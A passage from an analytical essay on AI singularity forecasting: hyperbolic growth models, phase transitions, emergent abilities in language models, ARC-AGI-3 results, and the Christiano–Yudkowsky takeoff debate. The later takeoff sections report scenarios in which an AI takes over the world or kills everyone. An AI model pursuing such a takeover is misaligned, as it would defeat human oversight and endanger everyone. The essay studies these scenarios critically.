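Several mechanisms can produce the same hyperbolic curve. Von Foerster explained it with coalitions, Kremer with inventors, and Yakovenko with a feedback between population and fossil fuels. Yakovenko also points out that other researchers derived the same equation for speculative bubbles, in which rising prices attract money that raises them further. A good fit is evidence for the equation, but it doesn't show which mechanism produced the curve.

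How long population growth lasts depends on its mechanism. If it comes from coalitions, it might continue until people run out of space. If it comes from people turning extra income into extra children, it ends when they stop doing so. In 1960 both explanations fitted the population totals about equally well. To choose between them, a demographer would have needed evidence about families, such as whether richer parents were having fewer children, because more estimates of medieval population would not have helped.

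Rocha adds that people can respond to a trend, a point von Foerster understood well as a specialist in self-regulating systems. Governments and parents may change their behaviour when the population grows too large, whereas neutrons don't react to their own numbers. AI companies can also respond, by pausing training or spending more on chips when they see progress speed up.

### Whether AI could restore the old loop

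The failure of the population forecast can support the case for an AI singularity, even though it seems to count against it. The writer Scott Alexander makes this argument in an essay, released in audio form by the SSC Podcast (2019), and credits most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. For most of history, greater wealth meant more food, more food meant more people, and some of those people made discoveries that increased wealth. Around 1960 that loop broke, and the time the world economy took to double stopped falling. Economies kept growing, but population no longer grew to match, and the machines bought with the extra wealth could do physical work but couldn't invent anything.

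AI could reconnect the loop, because a society could spend its wealth on more AI researchers. They wouldn't have to be much smarter than people, since the old loop worked with ordinary human intelligence, and they wouldn't need twenty years to grow up. Alexander called the argument very speculative and expected growth to meet some other bottleneck eventually.

The events of 1960 to 2026 don't rule out accelerating growth, because the acceleration ended when one link failed, and AI might replace that link. But the new loop also has to be strong enough, and Kremer's work suggests that the old one was unusually strong. His general model uses the same research equation that economists now apply to AI. Assuming that technology improves by 2 percent a year while the population grows by 1 percent, he gets values equivalent to λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, which make the returns to research effort, r, equal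 to 2.

Ideas were getting harder to find, since β was above 0, but each improvement supported many more inventors. Kremer puts the share of output that depends on land at about one-third, which means that doubling technology allows eight times as many people to live at the same income. Population growth would therefore have accelerated with any r above one-third. In the simplest model of automated AI research, doubling software efficiency only doubles the number of AI researchers, so r has to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate.

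Alexander's version of the loop includes more than software, because wealth can also buy chips and power stations. That makes it more like the historical loop, but also slower, since somebody has to build them. So the long history of accelerating growth is reasonable evidence that a loop between wealth and research can accelerate. It is only weak evidence about whether AI software could do so alone, and no evidence about whether it would take months or decades.

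### Whether the turning point moves with the observer

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a different objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium, 2006). He argued that an exponential curve has no special moment. On ordinary axes, it looks almost flat for a long time and then seems to rise steeply just before the present. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn such a curve in 1800, the steep part would have appeared around 1800, and someone in 3006 will see it around 3006.

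Kelly's main example was Ray Kurzweil's chart of the history of life and technology, in which major events come closer together over time. The chart measures time as years before the present, on a logarithmic scale. The blogger Kevin Drum extended its line to the present day, and it appeared to show a singularity happening then. This kind of scale squeezes everything towards the date the chart is drawn, so an observer in any century would get a similar picture.

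Kelly's objection is sound against anyone who finds a turning point in an exponential trend such as Moore's law. It doesn't apply to hyperbolic growth, which Yakovenko contrasts with exponential growth on this point. According to von Foerster's equation, an observer in 1800 would have measured a doubling time of about 114 years, and an observer in 1900 a doubling time of about 64 years. In each case the singularity is roughly two doubling times away, so both would have predicted a date close to 2027. That forecast failed because people started having fewer children, not for the reason Kelly gives.

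In practice, one can therefore check whether the doubling time is shrinking. An apparent turning point reflects only the observer's position on the curve if the doubling time is constant. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, the pattern may point to a real date, but only as long as the mechanism behind it continues to operate.

Kurzweil replied that Kelly had misunderstood the metaphor. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not to a point where something becomes infinite. This avoids Kelly's objection to infinities, but it means that a curve of accelerating growth no longer shows where the horizon is. In 2026 a reader made a related argument to Kelly, that a phase transition is a change in how a system is organised and has nothing to do with the rate of growth. Kelly agreed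 that he had mixed up the two ideas, and that a phase transition could come "any day now".

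## The comparison with phase transitions and tipping points

If the singularity is a phase transition, as Kelly's reader suggested, a growth curve may give little sign of it. A pan of water on a stove warms steadily, and temperature readings up to 90°C don't show that it will turn to steam. But physicists can explain why water boils, and anyone who applies the idea to AI should be able to name the condition that varies, the quantity that changes, the interaction that causes the change, and a measurement that would prove them wrong.

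### How iron loses its magnetism

Each atom in a piece of iron acts as a tiny magnet. Neighbouring atoms tend to line up, while heat knocks them out of line. The condition that varies is the temperature, and the quantity that changes is the magnetisation, m, which is 1 when all the atoms point the same way and 0 when they point in random directions. The critical value is about 770°C, above which iron is no longer a permanent magnet.

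In the simplest model, each atom responds to the average direction of all the others:

m = tanh(m × T_c/T)

T is the temperature measured from absolute zero, and T_c is its critical value. Solving for m gives:

| Temperature as a share of the critical value | Magnetisation, m |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.17 |
| 99.9% | 0.05 |
| 100% or more | 0 |

More than half of the magnetisation disappears over the last tenth of the rise to the critical temperature, but it never jumps. Some other transitions do involve a jump, such as the change in density when water boils. The model also contains positive feedback, because aligned atoms help to align others, but the magnetisation still settles at a fixed level at any given temperature. A phase transition therefore doesn't require runaway growth.

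The change is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large piece of iron. As the iron approaches the critical temperature, its atoms influence each other over increasing distances, but never over more than the width of the piece. In a cluster of a few hundred atoms, magnetisation therefore fades gradually over a range of temperatures. An ordinary nail contains so many atoms that this smoothing is too small to notice.

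### Tipping points and their warning signs

A tipping point is a value of some condition at which a stable state disappears. Suppose a magnetised grain of iron, well below its critical temperature, sits in a magnetic field opposite to its magnetisation. As the field slowly gets stronger, the magnetisation at first keeps its direction, because the grain's atoms keep each other aligned. At a certain field strength that state stops being stable. The magnetisation then flips, and it stays flipped after the field is switched off.

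Close to many tipping points, a system roughly follows the equation

dx/dt = a − x²

where x is the state of the system and a is the distance left to the tipping point. While a is above 0, x rests at √a and returns there after a small disturbance. Once a falls below 0 there is no resting point, and x keeps falling until something outside the equation stops it.

| Distance left, a | Resting point | Time for a small disturbance to shrink by 63% |
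|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 50 |

Slower recovery is the best-known warning sign. Larger fluctuations are another, because the effect of each small random disturbance is still fading when the next one arrives. If the disturbances stay the same size, the variance of x rises tenfold as a falls from 1 to 0.01. But there may be no warning if one large shock pushes the system out of its stable state, or if the condition changes too fast to measure the recovery.

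These signs are hard to look for in AI because they depend on a system having a resting state, and AI capability keeps growing. The nearest equivalent is one AI project's small lead over another, which in Burtsev's model fades more slowly as the recursive reproduction number approaches 1. Increasingly long-lasting leads would be some warning, although companies gain and lose leads for many other reasons.

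### Huberman and Hogg's networks

Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg applied phase transitions to AI in 1987. They imagined a large program in which each process sets off z others on average. Luu (2017), in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*, explains that one process then leads to 1/(1 − z) processes in total, as long as z is below 1. At z = 1 the total becomes infinite, as in a chain reaction. If the chain can have only d levels, the total is (1 − z^d)/(1 − z), or d when z is exactly 1:

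| z | Total with 10 levels | Total with 100 levels | Total with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 100 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | about 138,000 | infinite |

Raising z from 0.9 to 1.1 more than doubles the total with 10 levels, but multiplies it by almost 14,000 with 100 levels. Someone who experimented only with small programs could easily miss the transition.

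The model also applies to programs that search for a solution. Suppose a program has ten options at every step, only one of them right, and uses a rule of thumb to reject the wrong ones. If each wrong option has a 5 percent chance of getting past the rule, the program examines about 1.5 options per step of the solution. At 9.9 percent, it examines about 46. Above 10 percent, the work grows exponentially with the length of the solution. A slightly better rule can therefore make an impractical search manageable, and an AI system can suddenly gain an ability this way. *Phase Transitions*, a text on hard search problems, describes similar transitions that become more abrupt as the problems get larger.

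In *Observation of Phase Transitions in Spreading Activation Networks* (1987), Shrager, Hogg and Huberman tested the theory on simulated networks of 100 nodes. Psychologists used such networks as models of memory, in which thinking of one concept activates related ones. The experimenters kept one node active and varied the number of links from 20 to 100. According to the theory, the transition should occur at 50 links. The share of active nodes rose gradually, as expected in such a small network, but the relative differences between trials peaked at about 50 links.

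They also varied the ratio of the activity nodes passed on to the activity they lost. The network always settled down when this ratio was below 1, but when it was above 1, activity kept growing until it reached the experimenters' cut-off. Networks just below the threshold took longest to settle, the same slow recovery that can precede a tipping point.

This comparison meets all four requirements. The condition is the number of links or the ratio, the quantity is the activity, and the interaction is the passing of activity between nodes. The prediction would have failed if networks with a ratio well above 1 had settled down. *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (Chover, 1987) adds that a finite network may change its behaviour qualitatively at a critical value even without a phase transition in the strict sense.

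But these networks don't improve themselves. They are evidence that an AI program can have a phase transition, not that AI progress has one. Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, still prefers Huberman and Hogg's approach over extrapolating growth curves, because exponential growth doesn't necessarily produce a new kind of thing. He points out that cars that get exponentially faster won't turn into elephants.

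### Applying the idea to the singularity

Near a phase transition, many quantities grow as a power of 1/(T − T_c), so they would become infinite at the critical temperature in an infinitely large system. *Singularity and phase transition 2*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, conjectures that as the singularity approaches, some measure of science or technology grows in the same way. If so, a good fit to past data would reveal the singularity's date. The essay starts from the loop between population and knowledge that Kremer used to explain hyperbolic growth. To explain why population stopped following this curve, it replaces the number of people with "science-producing power", which computers can also supply. It suggests looking for the curve in total computing power, the hours people and computers spend on science, or the volume of published papers and code.

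Time is a poor substitute for temperature, though. A physicist can hold iron at 760°C for a week, or heat and cool it across the critical point repeatedly, but nobody can do the same with time. The interaction in the essay is the familiar loop between people and knowledge, so the essay mostly redescribes hyperbolic growth in the language of physics. Its test is also hard to fail, because with so many candidate measures, and no fixed rule for how many computers equal one scientist, at least one measure will probably fit the curve for a while. By the essay's own account, extra nonlinear terms in its equations could remove the singularity altogether.

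Runchey's *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials* describes a stricter test that uses a single measure, METR's time horizon. The model includes a critical date, so it is wrong if that date passes without a change of regime. This is an improvement, but a fit may not give a precise date, as Johansen and Sornette found with population data. A real transition can also come late, just as very pure water can stay liquid well below 0°C until a speck of dust or ice starts the freezing.

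A footnote in Erden's (2025) *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* calls the singularity a critical threshold "similar to phase transitions". It doesn't specify what condition has to pass the threshold or at what value, so no measurement could refute it. Erden's main argument, about recursive improvement, is that evolution and technology accelerate because they build new things out of old ones. Erden thinks current AI can't do this, because neural networks destroy old knowledge when they learn something new and depend on extensive trial and error instead of planning with a model of the world. These claims can be tested, unlike the one in the footnote.

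### Abilities that appear suddenly in larger models

The best-known evidence of abrupt change in AI comes from language models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. As training compute increases, test scores for such an ability stay near random guessing and then rise steeply. Wei and colleagues call this a phase transition and cite Huberman and Hogg.

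For example, GPT-3 models scored almost nothing on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and about 2 × 10²² training operations. LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, but PaLM scored above chance with 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations.

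Here the condition is training compute and the quantity is the test score. The critical value is less clear, since it differs between model families and can fall when the training data improve. Wei and colleagues also found few convincing explanations for the rise.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the scoring rule often causes it. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets all L tokens right with probability p^L. A rule that gives no credit for partly correct answers turns steady progress into a sudden rise:

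| Chance of getting each token right | Whole 5-token answer right | Whole 20-token answer right | Average errors in 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 0.08% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5 |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 0.05 |

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the way answers are scored can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. It gave GPT-3 models of four sizes two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only fully correct answers counted, the ability appeared suddenly for answers of four or five digits. When the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model got more answers exactly right than expected by chance, which the earlier tests had been too short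 to detect.

They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities researchers had claimed on it. Finally, they produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by counting an image as correct only if its error was below a cut-off.

This is strong evidence that many of the jumps come from scoring, but not that all of them do. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may have genuine emergent abilities.

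A smooth score can also mislead. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to remove jumps on multiple-choice tests. It measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer, so lower is better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that this score can improve without any gain in ability. With four options, a model that always puts all its confidence in the same one averages 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75, even though neither has learned anything about the questions.

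The same paper compares models by training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, instead of by size. It concludes, in a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that abilities appear when the loss reaches "a certain tipping point", even when the scores are continuous. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also disputes that changing the score removes the jumps, citing tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness as contested.

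### Why identical models can differ

Most of these studies looked at one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, instead trained small models from hundreds of random starting points. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that had learned the general method and one that hadn't. The split remained under a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule didn't create it.

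The probability of success, however, rose gradually with size. Someone who trained one model of each size would see a jump at whichever size first happened to produce a successful model. Zhao and colleagues did find one sharp threshold at three layers, where successful models first appeared, but most models succeeded only at larger sizes.

They found a similar split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final layers in 80 different ways and retrained each version on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most versions scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the right format. At 10 percent, the versions' scores split into two groups, and above 20 percent, all of them scored about as well as guessing or better.

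A small sample of matter near a transition such as boiling also tends to be in one state or the other, with little in between. The range of temperatures where this happens narrows as the sample grows. Researchers could look for the same pattern by varying the mixture for models of many sizes. If the range of mixtures stayed just as wide in larger models, the comparison with a phase transition would be much weaker.

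Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, with ten random starting points for each size, using copies that the developers had saved throughout training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability that a model gave to the right number stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between two consecutive copies, typically 1,000 steps apart in a 143,000-step training run. Larger models usually learned the task earlier, but the exact moment was random.

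The sudden rise coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words it draws on. To continue the sequence, the model needs both a head that looks at the previous number and another that copies what followed that number last time. The researchers gave the copy of the model from just before the rise the attention patterns that 16 heads had just after it, and this recovered most of the ability.

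This fits the idea of a phase transition better than any other evidence from language models. The condition is the amount of training, the quantity is the probability of a right answer, and the interaction is between heads that depend on each other. The explanation would have failed if imposing the patterns had made no difference. But the models were small, with at most 410 million parameters, and the tasks were simple.

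### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1 percent to 79 percent

The most dramatic recent jump came on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games on a grid of coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. When the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the test in March, people could solve every game, while the leading AI systems all scored below 1 percent.

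| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model's provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The March score comes from Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026), the May score from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026).

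The scoring rule makes progress look more sudden than it is. The score for each level is the square of the AI's efficiency, so an AI that needs twice as many actions as a person earns 25 percent. Suppose an AI solves every level but needs 16 times as many actions as a person, and each new version halves that number. Its scores would be 0.4, 1.6, 6, 25 and 100 percent. The AI would improve at a steady rate, but its score would stay below 2 percent for the first two versions and then rise sharply. Later levels also count for more (*Schema*, 2026), so an AI that can finish only the early ones gets a low score.

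But scoring is probably only part of the explanation. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that solved a game might need many more actions than a person. Instead, it found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. The underlying behaviour was therefore close to all-or-nothing, as in Zhao and colleagues' two groups of models.

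The score also depends a great deal on the setup. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, while the adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. At a low reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 percent with the standard setup and 98.0 percent with the adapted one. OpenAI and ARC Prize had already discussed the right settings for an earlier model in August. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder Chollet accepted general-purpose settings available to all customers but ruled out tools made for the test. The 62.7 percent on the standard setup is therefore the fairer figure to compare with earlier scores, and it is still an enormous rise.

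A single obstacle could also hold back the score on every game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the main difficulty is perception rather than planning. If so, a model that learned to see the grids properly might improve on most of the games at once, even if its other abilities hardly changed. Companies can also train for a particular kind of test. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects this happened, perhaps by accident, with the two previous versions of its test. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 used the right colours for the numbers in a puzzle without being told which number stood for which colour.

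ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, which seems fair for this kind of task. The result also counts against one of Erden's claims, since the model worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, wrote them down in a compact notation and used them to plan, all with fewer actions than most people needed. But the result doesn't identify a phase transition. The scores compare models that different companies released at different times, and these may differ in size, data and training methods, so the scores can't show which condition passed a critical value. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most research.

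### From a jump in ability to a jump in research

A model can gain many abilities abruptly while its overall progress stays smooth. If it learns a thousand equally important skills, each suddenly but at a different time, each adds only a tenth of a percent to the total. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a hypothesis that language consists of many separate subtasks and that larger networks learn more of them. This would explain how training loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear suddenly.

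A new ability's effect on AI research depends on how much other work was held up without it. In Tadepalli's weak-link calculation, when tasks can't replace each other at all, cutting the share of human-only tasks from 50 to 45 percent raises the maximum amount of research from 2 to 2.2 times the original. Cutting it from 6 to 1 percent automates the same share of tasks but raises the maximum from about 17 to 100 times the original. A test of puzzle games can't distinguish between these two cases, and in September ARC Prize was still exploring how a future test might measure recursive self-improvement.

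Even a large jump in the amount of research would be a single step up unless the feedback was strong enough to keep progress accelerating. The best candidate for a phase transition in AI research is therefore the point where the recursive reproduction number passes 1. The condition would be the strength of the feedback, the quantity would be how fast an extra gain in capability grows, and the interaction would be AI's contribution to better AI. The comparison would fail if extra gains kept fading after the number passed 1. In Burtsev's model, this transition is more like the magnetic transition in iron than like boiling, because the growth rate of an extra gain rises smoothly from zero as the feedback passes the threshold.

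## Whether an acceleration would be sudden or unpredictable

A transition as smooth as the one in Burtsev's model could still lead to extremely fast progress. People who call the singularity nonlinear often mean that it would be fast, sudden and unpredictable. A fast process changes a lot in little calendar time. A sudden one breaks sharply with its earlier trend. In an unpredictable one, small gaps in a forecaster's knowledge lead to large errors. Each property can occur without the other two, so each needs its own evidence.

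### Predictable explosions and unpredictable numbers

The curve A = 1/(1 − t) goes to infinity at t = 1, but it rises without jumps, and anyone who knows the equation can calculate A at every earlier time. A slightly wrong measurement still gives a good forecast of the date. Suppose a forecaster measures A at t = 0.5 and gets 2.02 instead of the true value, 2. The time left on this curve is always 1/A, so the forecaster expects the singularity at t = 0.995 instead of t = 1. Forecasts of A itself get worse near the end. For t = 0.99, the forecaster expects A to be 198, but the true value is 100.

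The logistic map is unpredictable without growing at all. It is a rule for calculating the next value of x from the current one:

next x = 4x(1 − x)

If x starts between 0 and 1, it never leaves that range. The table follows two series whose starting values differ by a millionth:

| Step | First series | Second series | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 | 0.00002 |
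| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |
| 25 | 0.997 | 0.171 | 0.826 |

On average the gap doubles at each step, until it is about as large as the range allows. Forecasting ten steps further ahead therefore requires a starting value about a thousand times more accurate. Forecasts soon become useless, even though the rule is exact and involves no randomness. Mathematicians call this behaviour chaos.

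Some facts about x are still predictable. In the long run, from almost any starting value, x spends half its steps above 0.5 and a third above 0.75. So a claim that something is unpredictable has to specify which feature nobody can predict.

The growth equation dA/dt = A^p lies between these two examples when p is close to 1. Starting from A = 1, it gives:

| Time | p = 0.99 | p = 1 | p = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
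| 1 | 2.70 | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| 10 | about 14,000 | about 22,000 | about 38,000 |
| 50 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10²¹ | 1 × 10³⁰ |
| 100 | 1 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10⁴³ | infinite |

An error of 0.01 in p changes A by only half a percent at t = 1, but it determines whether A ever becomes infinite. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns to AI research are far less precise than that. So a forecaster might predict the next doubling or two of AI efficiency quite well without being able to predict the long run. Measuring today's AI more accurately would help less than measuring the starting point does with the logistic map, because here the error is in the rule. Even a perfect estimate of p would apply only to the levels AI has already reached.

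### Vinge's wall across the future

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) gave a reason to expect unpredictability that doesn't depend on any equation. Animals mostly adapt only as fast as natural selection can try out changes in the real world. People can imagine the consequences of an action before taking it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. Vinge argued that machines able to simulate consequences much faster than people would leave the human past as far behind as people have left the other animals.

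Vinge wrote that at the singularity "our models must be discarded". He said science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations soon led to something they couldn't know. He also thought the event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it, perhaps while they were just adjusting some parameters, and he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two later. The warning signs that come before some tipping points might not help the researchers, since those signs depend on a resting state that AI progress lacks.

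Vinge's argument that the future would become unpredictable depends on what kind of superhuman mind appears. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for a different kind of mind. He doubted that speed alone could produce the strong kind, just as he doubted that a thousand years of thinking would give a dog any human insight. People might struggle to keep up with a weakly superhuman AI, but they could understand its discoveries given enough time. His argument therefore requires strong superhumanity, and evidence that AI progress is getting faster doesn't show that this is coming.

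Yudkowsky described the extreme form of this view in 2007. It holds that you would have to play as well as the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it would move, so the future after smarter-than-human AI must be absolutely unpredictable. This conclusion goes too far, because an amateur who can't predict Deep Blue's moves can still safely predict that it will win. Similarly, people who knew a superintelligent AI's goals might predict some of the results without being able to predict how it would achieve them.

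Vinge's view is also hard to reconcile with extrapolating a curve to predict a date, as Yudkowsky pointed out about Moore's law. Vinge himself wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. This forecast does not contradict his view outright, because he used the trend only up to the event. But if AI starts to speed up hardware design before it surpasses people, hardware progress could depart from the trend before superhuman intelligence arrives.

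Vinge thought the world after the singularity would be partly predictable. He expected its minds to communicate over extremely fast networks, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. Supporters of the intelligence explosion argument make an even bolder prediction, that AI will climb far above the human level before it meets any physical limit, so they can't also maintain that the outcome is completely unpredictable.

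### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2018 essay that AI's "takeoff", its rise from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one, would probably be gradual. His basic argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated the essay section by section.

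He also argued that if it is worth spending a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth spending half as much on one that could merely transform it. Whoever did so would make enormous profits for six months. Powerful AI should therefore arrive in a world that slightly weaker AI has already changed.

Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent a year, doubling takes about 23 years, so even his slow takeoff would be an economic upheaval.

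The research group AI Impacts applied a general version of this test to the past, looking for times when world output doubled without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and another likely one between 10,000 and 4000 BC. By this standard, even the Industrial Revolution was gradual. But estimates of prehistoric output are very rough, so we can learn little from the two exceptions.

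The word "slow" has caused confusion. Nick Bostrom had used it for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, so Christiano's slow takeoff would probably count as moderate on his scale, lasting months or years. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's argument, points out that even his gradual takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* similarly compares a continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. In Tom Davidson's model, which the article discusses, AI goes from a fifth of all jobs to all of them in about three years.

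Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

His test can also label smooth progress as fast. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at a thousandth of the rest and grows fivefold every year, while the rest grows by 3 percent:

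| Year | AI-driven output | Other output | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | 103 | 3% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 106 | 5% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 109 | 12% |
| 4 | 62.5 | 113 | 44% |
| 5 | 312.5 | 116 | 145% |

World output more than doubles in the fifth year, after growing by only 75 percent over the previous four. This takeoff is therefore fast by Christiano's test, even though the AI part grew at a constant percentage rate. Anyone watching only world output would see almost nothing for two years and then an apparent explosion.

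### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful AI will have a precursor that people will be able to find afterwards, but he denies that the precursor must have a similar effect on the world. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but none that flew 80 percent slower. No earlier cryptocurrency had 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

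He also expected law and bureaucracy to hold back the economic effects of weaker AI. A company could already design a vaccine in a day, so designing one in an hour would change little. He therefore expected world output to stay near its usual trend until an AI became powerful enough to bypass these obstacles, at which point he thought it would kill everyone.

His examples show that technical progress and its effects can follow very different curves. But they are hand-picked, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. The argument about bureaucracy also concerns vaccines, housing and trade more than software. An AI company can use a better programming tool in its own research without waiting for a regulator.

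Part of the disagreement is about feedback. Christiano argued that AI that is great at improving itself will come after AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replied that this isn't how feedback works, because a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 leads to very different behaviour from one of 1.001. He is right about the long run. Suppose each improvement leads to that many further improvements per cycle, and count everything that follows from the first:

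| Cycles | Total with a factor of 0.999 | Total with a factor of 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 105 |
| 10,000 | about 1,000 | about 22 million |

After 100 cycles the two are still hard to tell apart. That would be more than eight years if each cycle took a month, but if a cycle took a minute, the difference would become enormous within a week. Crossing the threshold is therefore sudden in calendar time only if the cycles are very short or the factor keeps rising well above 1. Yudkowsky thought the gap between mediocre and great self-improvement might be a month or even an hour, while Christiano's view requires a gap more like years.

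### How often technology jumps

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (Katja Grace, AI Impacts, 2018) reviews the arguments for a sudden jump. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. For example, computer chess made a bit over five years' worth of progress at once in 2007, but this didn't start an intelligence explosion.

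Jumps of more than ten years' progress seem to be rare. The review had verified about five, including nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and several others were likely but not yet verified. It left out cases where something existed for the first time, such as the first scooter of a particular brand. The investigation was unfinished, so five is not a complete count.

Grace then asked whether AI is likely to be an exception. One argument that it is says developers can run a huge number of copies of the first human-level AI once they build it. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. Copying can make a jump bigger, but something else has to cause it. A new audio player, for example, can spread to millions of computers, but it usually replaces one that was only slightly worse.

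Another argument is that steady technical progress can cross a threshold where its value rises suddenly. For example, a slightly better boat may be the first that can reach the next island. Grace's counterexample is a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel at 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend far more to reach that speed, so the gun would also cost far more, and its usefulness for the money might not jump. This reply seems weaker for AI, because a company that has paid to train a model can run many copies of it, and the resulting improvement may be worth much more than the training cost.

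According to the review, a self-improvement feedback loop doesn't strictly produce a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the one before. The loop could also begin when AI matches people at some tasks, such as AI development, which may be well before it matches them at everything. Partial feedback would therefore give some warning before full feedback began, unless the growth rate rose so quickly that people experienced it as a jump.

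Grace added that positive feedback loops are common but rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate the world, so we need some special reason to expect that AI's loop will. That is a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing else about the loop. It counts for less once we have even rough estimates of the loop's strength, because those estimates are about AI research specifically.

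The review found none of the arguments convincing but called the question open, and it listed findings that would change its conclusion. One was a substantial jump in AI performance on a measure people had already been trying to improve. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 between May and September 2026 is a candidate, but the test was then only six months old and had hardly any earlier trend for comparison, so nobody can say how many years of progress the rise represents.

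### Humans and chimpanzees

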